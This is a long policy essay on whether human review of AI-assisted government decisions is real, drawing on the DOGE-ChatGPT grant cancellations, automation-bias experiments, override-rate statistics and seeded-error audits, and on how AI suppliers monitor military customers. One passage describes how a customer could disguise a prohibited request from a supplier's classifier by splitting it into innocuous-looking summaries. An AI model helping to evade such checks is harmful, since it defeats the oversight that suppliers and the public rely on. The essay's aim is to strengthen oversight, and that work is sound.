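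The best remedy is to require officials to give a reason whenever they act against a migrant, instead of whenever they disagree with the tool. Accepting a harsh recommendation would then take as long as rejecting it.

### Grants that nobody read

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Two young employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting unit, used ChatGPT to select many of the grants. A federal judge's ruling on the cancellations, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026), describes in unusual detail how they did it.

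NEH staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. Justin Fox, one of the DOGE employees, then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had marked as unconnected. He pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked whether each one related "at all to DEI". Each answer had to begin with "Yes" or "No" and give an explanation in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

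ChatGPT wrongly classified some projects as DEI, including a history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes and a whaling museum's exhibition, which it flagged because the museum had promised an "inclusive" experience. A glance at either application would probably have exposed the mistake, but neither Fox nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh opened the applications. In court, the government could not give one example of Fox reading ChatGPT's explanation, disagreeing with it and sparing the grant. About 1,477 grants were listed for cancellation and only about 40 from the Biden years were kept, so DOGE cancelled roughly 97%.

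A second official, Michael McDonald, could in theory have stopped this. As acting chairman of the NEH, he had legal authority over its grants. He did not know that the explanations came from ChatGPT, but he noticed that some of them made no sense and emailed DOGE to ask that it spare those grants. In the same email, he conceded that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them.

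The agency head spotted mistakes but had no practical control, and the two people who did have it did not look at the files. McMahon called the chairman's name on the letters "simply a fig leaf". She also rejected the government's argument that any discrimination was ChatGPT's doing, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers.

The cancellations cost some people most of a year's income. Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant that required a year's leave from her job. DOGE cancelled it four weeks before her leave was due to start. A drafter who thinks of high-stakes decisions only as benefits, visas and arrests would leave out grant cancellations like hers.

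McMahon held that cancelling the grants violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal power to do it. She did not hold that officials must read a file before acting on an AI system's answer. If Fox had studied all the applications and cancelled the same grants for the same reasons, the decisions would still have been unlawful. After the May 2026 ruling, it was not immediately clear whether the government would appeal, according to the Free Speech Center's *Judge rules Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional*.

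The influence test alone might miss this case. On the day they first met the NEH's leaders, Cavanaugh sent McDonald a list of 1,295 "Biden Grants" that still had money to recover, and McDonald later testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate". If DOGE would have cancelled nearly everything anyway, ChatGPT only supplied the reasons, and an agency could argue that the output had no influence. The argument fails if the contract also covers decisions in which nobody with the power to decide considered the application, as happened here.

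The court learned all this only because the judge ordered the government to complete its record. The government had first produced 27 documents as the complete record, and none showed that DOGE had used ChatGPT. After the order, it produced about 3,700 more. A supplier that relies on the agency's own description of its review could easily get a similarly incomplete account.

### When officials disagree for good reasons

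Frequent agreement can be justified. Before 2025, NEH chairmen accepted the recommendations of the agency's expert council more than 90% of the time. By the time a proposal reached the chairman, outside scholars had judged it and staff and the council had reviewed it, so the chairman had good grounds to agree. Fox had no such grounds for agreeing with ChatGPT.

Officials can also depart from a system's output often and well. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool scores telephone reports of suspected child abuse or neglect, and call screeners decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a fault gave some families the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Cheng and colleagues (2022) later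 found that, in the same county, following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the screeners' decisions reduced it to nine points. The screeners were clearly doing more than approving scores, although the smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was right.

The screeners' main advantage was knowing what the caller had alleged, which the score did not take into account. They could therefore notice when a high score did not fit a trivial complaint, and they had the power to choose either result. The Arkansas nurses had comparable information but could not change the result. Fox could have changed it but ignored the information. The Polish clerks had both the information and the power, but little reason to use them.

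Allegheny also suggests that unequal effort matters less when officials have good independent information. Getting a supervisor's approval takes at least as much effort as writing an explanation for IPIC, yet the screeners still departed from wrong scores. But a screener who leaves a child in danger may have to live with the consequences, so an official approving 300 benefit terminations probably won't be as persistent.

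### What would reveal each defect

The override rate would have looked suspicious in several of these systems, but it would not have shown what was wrong. The agency or an auditor needs different evidence to identify each defect.

| Defect | System | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No reasons shown | Dutch childcare benefits | A copy of the screen the official saw, and a sample of automatically approved cases to check for the same mistakes |
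| No time or incentive | Polish job-seeker profiles | Minutes spent on each case, workload targets, and staff's private opinion of a sample of results they left unchanged |
| No authority | Arkansas home care | The official's software permissions and written instructions, and cases in which the assessment records a need that the result does not meet |
| Skewed options | ICE detention program | A list of every recommendation the system can make, with the date of each change and the outcomes before and after it |
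| Unequal effort | Home Office IPIC tool | The steps and time needed to accept and to reject, and the rejection rate during a trial in which both take equal effort |
| No independent look at the file | US humanities grants | A log of the documents opened before the decision, and whether the official's reasons contain any fact that was missing from the output |

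## Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes? What experiments show

An agency could fix all six of these defects and still not know whether its officials would notice a wrong output. Recent experiments suggest that reviewers catch most of a system's mistakes when they can check each one against a document in front of them. But many reviewers miss wrong answers that look well supported, and many can also miss biased ones. Few of the experiments took place in a real agency.

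*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces two kinds of error. People commit an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An official who approves a termination that the system wrongly recommended commits an error of commission.

### Quotations and citations

The main court in Los Angeles handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which creditors can win when the other side never replies. Court staff spend about four minutes checking each request. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 92 of them for *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) and found six with defects serious enough to block a judgment. The court had granted all 92. No AI was involved, so people can approve defective requests even when no machine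 has recommended it.

The researchers then built an assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 language model. For each of seven legal requirements, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passage in the case file that it relies on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and gave each student up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took 26% less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes and did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. But some of them accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had got right.

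Debtors gained less than the average suggests. In 11 of the reviews, a defect should have blocked the judgment. Students rejected about eight of these without the assistant and about nine with it. The assistant helped debtors more in the 18 reviews where the creditor had asked for too much, of which students caught about 11 without it and 17 with it. Much of the remaining improvement came from students raising fewer objections to paperwork that was in order, which mostly helps creditors.

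Citations had a worse effect on doctors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compares 736 answers doctors gave to medical questions with and without a language model's advice. The advice corrected nearly five wrong answers for every right one it spoiled. When the doctors thought a cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

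If benefits officials behaved like these doctors, they would catch about 14 of the 15 mistakes in a day's 300 terminations when the citations looked weak, but only about five when the citations looked convincing. The comparison is rough, and the citations may not have caused the whole difference, because a doctor who already believes an answer may judge its source less critically. The law students also had an advantage over the doctors because their quotations came from the case file. Finding the right page could settle whether a creditor had proved the date of the last payment, while even a genuine medical article may not settle what is wrong with a particular patient.

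### Frequent disagreement that did not stop discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether professionals would correct a biased system. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a timed addition task or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

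One group decided without AI grades. Another saw grades from an AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The screen showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the biased one, and they chose the applicant with the clearly better grade only about 55% of the time. Even so, those who saw the biased grades discriminated against women, whereas professionals deciding alone had slightly favoured them. The fair system removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

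An agency could truthfully report that its staff reject nearly half of such a system's recommendations while the system still made the agency's decisions more discriminatory. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence that reviewers are catching the errors that matter. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's in-house policy unit, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The stakes in the experiment were small, at about €6 or less per person, and recruiters might take more care over a real hire. But they would also have an employer to please, and in follow-up interviews the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

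Earlier research suggests that people do not simply obey machines. In a study that Gaudeul and colleagues cite, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants deferred no more to an algorithm than to a human expert. But they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This is selective deference, meaning that people follow advice that fits what they already believe. The pattern did not appear in a later round with civil servants, held shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, perhaps because the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination.

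Dutch police officers also deferred selectively. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed them recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and the officers trusted and followed those that matched their professional intuition. Snow's interviews in *From satisficing to artificing* suggest that most front-line officials combine a tool's advice with their own judgment and few simply defer to it, though people may not notice or admit their own deference.

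Selective deference helps when the official's judgment is sound, because the official will resist a recommendation that looks wrong. But an official who already suspects a claimant tends to accept a mistaken recommendation against them, because it matches the official's prejudice. A second official who hasn't met the claimant or seen the first decision might catch some of these mistakes.

### Child protection, where review worked best

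Allegheny County's faulty scores remain the best evidence of how professionals respond to errors in real cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners sent an investigator in 66% of the cases the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and in 57% of the cases it marked only because of the fault. What the caller had said probably justified investigating some of the wrongly marked families.

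The screeners were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15 out of 20, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the rest. When the displayed score was too high, they showed a clear response only in the top band. Screeners may worry more about missing an abused child than about investigating an innocent family. The result may therefore not apply to benefits, where the claimant needs the official to notice that a score is too high.

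*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a later randomised trial in another US child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. The teams used it in at least 73% of those decisions.

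Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score, although the agency investigated no more families overall. The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring cases. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they no longer had to search through a family's history and could instead discuss what had changed and what the caller was now alleging. The researchers estimate that these teams made better decisions than the score alone would have produced.

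The trial measured actual harm to children, so it is stronger evidence than any laboratory task. But it tested whether access to a reasonably good tool helps, not how many wrong scores the teams caught. The comparison with full automation is an estimate, because the agency could not legally let the score decide. The trial also had five people discussing one family, which is very different from one official reviewing a list of 300 names.

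### Green's objection and the best reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 policies and argues, from the research available in 2021, that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges made the opposite mistake, often detaining defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing. Letting people override a system can therefore add errors as well as remove them.

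Green's second point is that oversight rules legitimize bad systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's doubts still apply if it does.

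Oversight also gives the people who chose the system someone else to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. All three companies behind the technology also blamed the operators. An AI supplier whose contract requires human review could make the same excuse.

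The strongest evidence against Green's view is the child protection trial, in which people and a score together apparently did better than either alone. The workers had information that the score lacked, time to discuss it and full freedom to decide, so Green's negative findings may apply more to badly designed review than to review in general. *Better together*, a legal article, adds that oversight also serves accountability and empathy, which have value even if the official catches few errors.

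The reply rebuts the claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but it leaves much of Green's argument unanswered. Green would keep people in decisions, but would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that its particular form of oversight works. The agency would test the review with laypeople, then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The child protection agency has evidence of roughly this kind, while the benefits agency with its approval button has none. A supplier should therefore require the agency to show that human review works as a safeguard, and should not accept review as a reason to permit an otherwise unsuitable use.

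### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Deciding before seeing the output** has the best support. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that it reduces over-reliance, and Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, also thinks it can help. The benefits official would read the file, record a provisional decision and only then see the score. Comparing the provisional and final decisions would also show the score's influence directly. If an official changed 40 decisions from "continue" to "terminate" in a month, someone could check what in those files justified the changes. An official could defeat this check by entering "terminate" every time, so the provisional decision needs a reason from the file.

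The order of opinions may matter less when the system's advice is very good. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial from the same year in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

Explanations help reviewers much less than their popularity suggests. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust, and they did not stop the Italian and German professionals from following a biased system. *AI Consilium* also reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not restore their accuracy. In one test in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to a prediction made people more confident but no more accurate. Experience may not help either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament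 Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

Explanations do help when checking them is easier than redoing the task, as it was for the law students. Showing less can also help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted reoffending more accurately when an algorithm selected which parts of a language model's analysis they saw than when they saw all of it. For a disability claim, "see page 212" is therefore likely to be more useful than a fluent paragraph about why the claimant scored 83.

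Training reduces some automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to verify the system's output. Practice at the underlying job may matter more. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that the Allegheny screeners did well partly because they had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, and wonder whether newer staff would do as well. An agency could preserve that skill by having officials decide some cases without the system.

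**Lower caseloads** probably help, though the evidence is indirect. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reviews older research which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. Time pressure has a similar effect. In Los Angeles, unaided students with up to ten minutes a case rejected most of the seriously defective requests, while court staff with about four minutes rejected none of the six in the audit. But the students also had a checklist and knew that researchers were watching. None of these experiments randomly varied the number of cases an official handled, so nobody knows whether 24 a day is few enough.

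There is also some evidence that **accountability** helps. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which people who had to answer socially for their decisions showed less automation bias. It matters whom they answer to. Officials who may have to explain a termination to a judge have a reason to read the file, but if they answer only to a manager with a savings target, they have a reason to agree with the system.

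Requiring **written reasons for accepting an output** remains untested. The closest evidence is an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. This result counts against tools such as IPIC, which make rejecting a recommendation slower than accepting it, but it doesn't show that an official who has to write a sentence before agreeing will read the file first.

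### The trial that nobody has run

A field trial with known errors would settle much of this. An agency would randomly assign its officials, for example, to see the score before or after making their own decision, and to handle 24 or 60 cases a day. It would place wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the officials caught. It would also count how many correct recommendations they rejected, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every mistake.

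De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial that showed reviewers wrong scores would be unethical in child protection, where a missed case could leave a child in danger. A benefits agency could avoid most of the harm by using closed cases whose correct result it already knows, or by holding every decision letter until someone has removed the planted mistakes. Officials who know about the trial will probably be more careful than usual, so the results would show review at close to its best.

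The trial would not need to be very large. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 75% takes about 150 planted mistakes in each group, and somewhat more because each official reviews several. Thirty officials who each reviewed one planted mistake a day could produce 300 in two working weeks. If officials who had the whole file, 20 minutes a case and a duty to reach their own decision first still missed half the mistakes, there would be no point in rewriting the review procedure again, and the supplier should prohibit the use.

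## Can a supplier tell that the line has been crossed?

A supplier that allows a use only if officials really review each case has to find out whether they do. In its February statement on the Pentagon agreement, OpenAI wrote that running the model only in the cloud would let it "independently verify" that its red lines are not crossed, partly through classifiers it keeps up to date.

For weapons, this claim has a physical basis. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model running on the device itself, and it supplies none for that purpose. But a model running in a data centre can rate contractors' employees for trustworthiness. OpenAI's statement gives separate reasons why the red lines on surveillance and weapons will hold, because Anthropic had raised doubts about those two, but it gives none for automated decisions.

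### What the supplier can see

Suppose the Department sends the model 5,000 personnel records and asks it to rate each person's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. A supplier that runs the model can log the account, the time and the number of requests, and a classifier can flag the word "trustworthiness". The ratings then leave the supplier's servers, so its log looks the same whether the Department cancels the pass of everyone below a cut-off overnight, has an officer click through the list, has an officer interview everyone on it, or deletes the ratings unread.

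A supplier can use its own records to partly check whether an agency has broken a ban on a named function, such as rating people's character. If the ban depends on what a person does with the output, the supplier needs evidence from the agency.

Even a function that the contract names is easy to disguise. The Department could ask the model to list each employee's debts, foreign relatives and late arrivals, then add up the points itself in a spreadsheet. The request would look like ordinary summarising to a classifier. Someone reading Justin Fox's questions to ChatGPT about humanities grants would have seen him sorting projects by topic, but not the cancellation letters that followed.

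Staff on site can see more. A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help government employees use the system. An engineer standing behind the security officer would notice that the screen shows only names and scores. But the engineer is there to make the system work for the customer, and may never visit the office that handles base passes. If the scheme is classified, the engineer may be unable to describe it to a company lawyer who has no clearance. The supplier therefore needs at least one person with clearance, outside the sales team, whom engineers can report to.

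Other suppliers may see less. The documents The Intercept received on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no oversight section, though the news outlet had not yet received the equivalent classified contracts. Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into its models and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

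Anthropic had a reason to stress in court how little it can see of the military's use of Claude. The government had labelled it a supply chain risk, and Newsday reports that Anthropic wanted to show it could not manipulate Claude inside classified networks. That lack of access may reassure the military, but it also means Anthropic can't easily tell whether the military is respecting the company's limits.

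### The "minimal refusal rates" document

A model's refusals can also alert a supplier. If the model declines to rate employees' loyalty and the Department keeps rephrasing the request, the supplier can see the repeated attempts in the log. If the model almost never refuses, the supplier has to rely on the classifiers to detect such requests.

As part of its lawsuit, The Intercept received a disputed version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that this was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording and that the Department had removed it. A Department spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI".

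But some evidence suggests that the document was final. The Intercept asked only for final contracts, and nothing it received was labelled a draft. A separate paper signed by both parties on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to the contents of an expanded P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and some days after that said it was not final. The 27 February contract has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out its text.

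Both parties to the contract deny that the phrase was in force, and they may well be right, since mistakes in releasing documents are common. The request was also understandable in itself, because the public version of ChatGPT refuses to help rank targets for drone strikes and a military customer would naturally want a model that answers more questions about war. But if the phrase had been in force, it would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's assurance that it keeps full control over its safeguards. Outsiders can't confirm whether it was in force until the government releases the text.

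### How Microsoft found out

The best-documented case of a large supplier enforcing a usage prohibition against a military began with a newspaper report. Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (May 2025) reported that the company had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or in other companies' clouds.

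In August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's cloud. Seven weeks later, Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the story and disabled some of the unit's services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith (2025) thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments to customers.

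Investigators did not open the customer's files in the second review either. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says they worked from the company's own business data, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Such records can support an allegation once somebody has made it, but the first review used the same kinds of records and did not find a breach.

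An AI supplier should therefore expect its first clue to come from a person, such as a caseworker or a claimant's lawyer, and the contract should forbid the agency from punishing staff who report a breach. Microsoft has since added a way for its own employees to raise concerns anonymously, but this helps only if an employee is close enough to the customer's work to see the problem.

### When users decide whether a rule covers them

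If the supplier can't see how the agency uses an output, it may ask the agency, but New York City's experience shows that it might learn little.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited each year for race and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer meets this test if it relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means.

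This test depends on how much the software influences the decision, and each employer judges that for itself. Two companies can use identical software, and one can avoid the law by claiming that its recruiters give more weight to the interview.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other employers may behave differently. A company with no audit on its website might use no such tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result, so the low numbers don't show that hundreds of companies broke the law. Of 26 companies that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation,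 in which nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption.

Companies also had a motive not to publish their audits. An audit showing that a tool favours white applicants could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit may cost the company far more than the law's penalties of $500 to $1,500 a day. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

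The city rarely caught violations. In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether its system for collecting them worked. Likewise, an AI supplier that hears no complaints about a benefits agency should be careful about concluding that the agency is complying with its contract. A further state audit in 2026 examined the city's reliance on its own agencies to report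 which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

A contract can avoid some of this by requiring the agency to file a short statement for every use of the system that affects people, and by treating a failure to file as a breach. The agency would have to include uses it believes the prohibition doesn't cover, and give its reasons. The supplier could then compare the statements with its logs. If the agency has declared that an account only translates letters, and the account produces 6,000 risk scores a month, the supplier can ask the agency to explain the scores.

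### What an override rate can prove

The agency will probably offer statistics, starting with how often its officials change the system's output. Suppose a share *e* of outputs is wrong. Officials catch a share *d* of the wrong ones, and wrongly change a share *f* of the right ones. The override rate is then:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

If 10% of outputs are wrong and officials change only 0.6% of all outputs, the rate in Poland's job centres, they catch at most 6% of the errors (0.6% ÷ 10%). They catch that many only if every change corrects an error.

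The calculation depends on knowing *e*. The table shows three agencies whose officials each change 60 outputs in 10,000.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs changed | Share of mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor system, weak review | 1,000 | 60 | 0 | 6% |
| Poor system, random changes | 1,000 | 6 | 54 | 0.6% |
| Good system, excellent review | 50 | 50 | 10 | 100% |

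All three report an override rate of 0.6%. A high rate is no easier to interpret, since officials can reach 10% by rejecting one output in ten at random.

The agency could estimate *e* by having a second team decide a random sample of cases without seeing the output. This is worth doing, but it is a slow way to measure how well officials review. If 5% of outputs are wrong, a sample of 400 files contains only about 20 mistakes, and at 20 minutes a file the second team would need more than 130 hours to find them. If officials had caught 10 of those 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

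Review times are easier to collect. If the benefits agency states that one of its two officials spends 20 minutes reviewing each termination, but reports 300 terminations in an eight-hour day, the supplier can tell that the statement is false without opening a file, because two officials could review only 48. A minimum review time helps with this kind of check, but it can't show that anyone read the files. The contract should treat times below the minimum as a reason to investigate, and should not count times above it as evidence of review.

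### Planting mistakes

The most direct measurement comes from seeded test cases, which are mixed in with real cases and have outputs the agency knows are wrong. Without estimating *e*, the agency can count how many of these errors the officials catch.

Suppose officials review 60 seeded cases and catch the mistake in every one. If they normally missed 5% of such mistakes, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.95 to the 60th power, or about 4.6%. So the agency can be roughly 95% confident that the miss rate is no more than about 5%. If officials missed three of the 60, the upper limit would rise to about 12%. Showing with the same confidence that they miss no more than 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss.

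At three seeded cases a day, the agency would reach 60 in four working weeks. The result would apply to the officials as a group. An official who caught all five of the mistakes they were shown might still miss as many as 45% of such mistakes, so the agency shouldn't rank or discipline people on a handful of cases.

The obvious way to cheat is to plant easy mistakes. Suppose 45 of the 60 cases give the claimant's age as 140, and the other 15 contain a subtler mistake, such as a cousin's wages in the claimant's file. Officials catch all 45 wrong ages but only three of the subtler mistakes. The agency reports a catch rate of 80%, but if the model's real mistakes are mostly of the subtler kind, officials catch about 20% of them.

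To prevent this, somebody outside the unit should choose the cases, and the agency should report results for each type of error separately. Decisions that a tribunal has overturned are a good source because they show mistakes the system made. Many people never appeal, so the outsider can add errors that the second team finds in its random sample. The set also needs some correct adverse outputs, or officials could pass by rejecting every output.

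A seeded case must not stop anyone's income. The agency can invent a claimant or use a closed file with the identifying details changed, and its payment software should automatically block any action on the case, so that no letter goes out if the test is forgotten. An official may try to telephone the claimant, so an invented claimant needs a number that a member of the test team answers. Testers should also remove the false records afterwards, because another office might rely on them or a later model might be trained on them. For targeting and detention, where one mistake could kill or imprison somebody, testers should use exercises on a separate system, even though people may be more alert there than at work.

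Seeded cases also can't reveal an unlawful rule such as Robodebt's income averaging, because officials who applied it correctly would pass the test.

### Suspend, terminate or send an auditor

Suspension is the quickest remedy, and the supplier can limit it to the part of the system that caused the breach. Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions but kept providing the Israeli ministry with other services, including cybersecurity. If a benefits agency's model both approves claims and flags people for termination, the supplier should switch off the flagging and leave the approvals running, so that claimants don't have to wait for their money because of the agency's breach.

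Withdrawing a service may have little effect on the customer. Microsoft could withdraw its help with the Israeli military's surveillance, but it could not end the surveillance itself. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that Microsoft's decision would cause "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the work to the military's hundreds of other Microsoft subscriptions. The ministry reportedly planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud.

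Termination is a stronger threat, but a supplier is less likely to carry it out. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI were worth up to $200 million each, and few companies would give up that much because an official in one office reviewed files too quickly. Once the contract ends, the supplier loses its logs and any right to inspect, and the agency can buy a model from a company that monitors its customers less closely. Termination makes most sense when an agency repeats a breach after a warning or refuses to let anyone investigate.

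An outside audit can answer the question that the supplier's logs leave open, although it can't prevent a violation by itself. The auditor can watch officials work, run the seeded cases and compare written reasons with the files. Audit quality matters a great deal, as the gap between one problem and 17 in New York shows. If the agency alone chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to find little, so both parties should agree on the auditor and the method before the system goes live. A supplier selling through GSA should put these rights in the order itself, because GSA's standard clause can override the supplier's own terms.

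These remedies work best in sequence. Unexplained figures would lead to an audit, a failed audit would lead to suspension of the function concerned, and a repeated failure would lead to termination. The supplier could skip the audit if software is cutting off people's income with no human involved, since thousands more would lose theirs during a three-month wait for the report.

If the system is classified, a cleared auditor could tell the company only the number of seeded cases, the number missed and whether the agency complied. That is still more than the company could learn from its logs. If the agency objects that even these numbers reveal how much it uses the system, the parties could agree that the auditor will report only whether officials met a fixed standard.

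A supplier's dependence on the customer is harder to fix. After Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" term, the Department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). By June, the Department had completed about two-thirds of the move to other suppliers, its chief technology officer said, according to MeriTalk. A supplier that knows its customer can replace it within months will hesitate to allege a breach.

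The customer also depends on the supplier, at least for a while. In her August ruling against one of the two designations, Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic even after labelling it a risk, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A supplier has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the agency wants the model and has not yet trained its staff on a rival's. That is the time to get the agency to agree that withholding the monthly figures or turning away the auditor is a breach, since the supplier can prove either one without seeing any claimant's file.

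## A clause that nominal review does not satisfy

Governments have published several model contracts for buying AI, but a supplier that wants to control how an agency uses its system will find little help in them. Public buyers wrote them to protect themselves, so nearly all the duties fall on the supplier.

The fullest example is the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a working document that the Commission does not treat as its official position. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. The supplier must also keep logs and allow the buyer one audit a year.

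Suppose the benefits agency had bought its model on these terms. The supplier provides a reject button and a training manual, and the official approves 300 terminations a day without opening a file. The supplier has met its obligations, and the agency is not in breach because the clauses do not regulate how it reviews cases. At most, the supplier might have to redesign the screen, because it must plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse" and it is foreseeable that an official with 300 cases to decide will click without reading.

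The EU terms do more for the person affected. An optional article requires the supplier to help the agency explain what part the system played in a decision, and lets the agency pass on the technical details. A drafter could add that article to any usage prohibition. The 2025 version aligned a 2023 text with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* page. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells was unimpressed by the revision.

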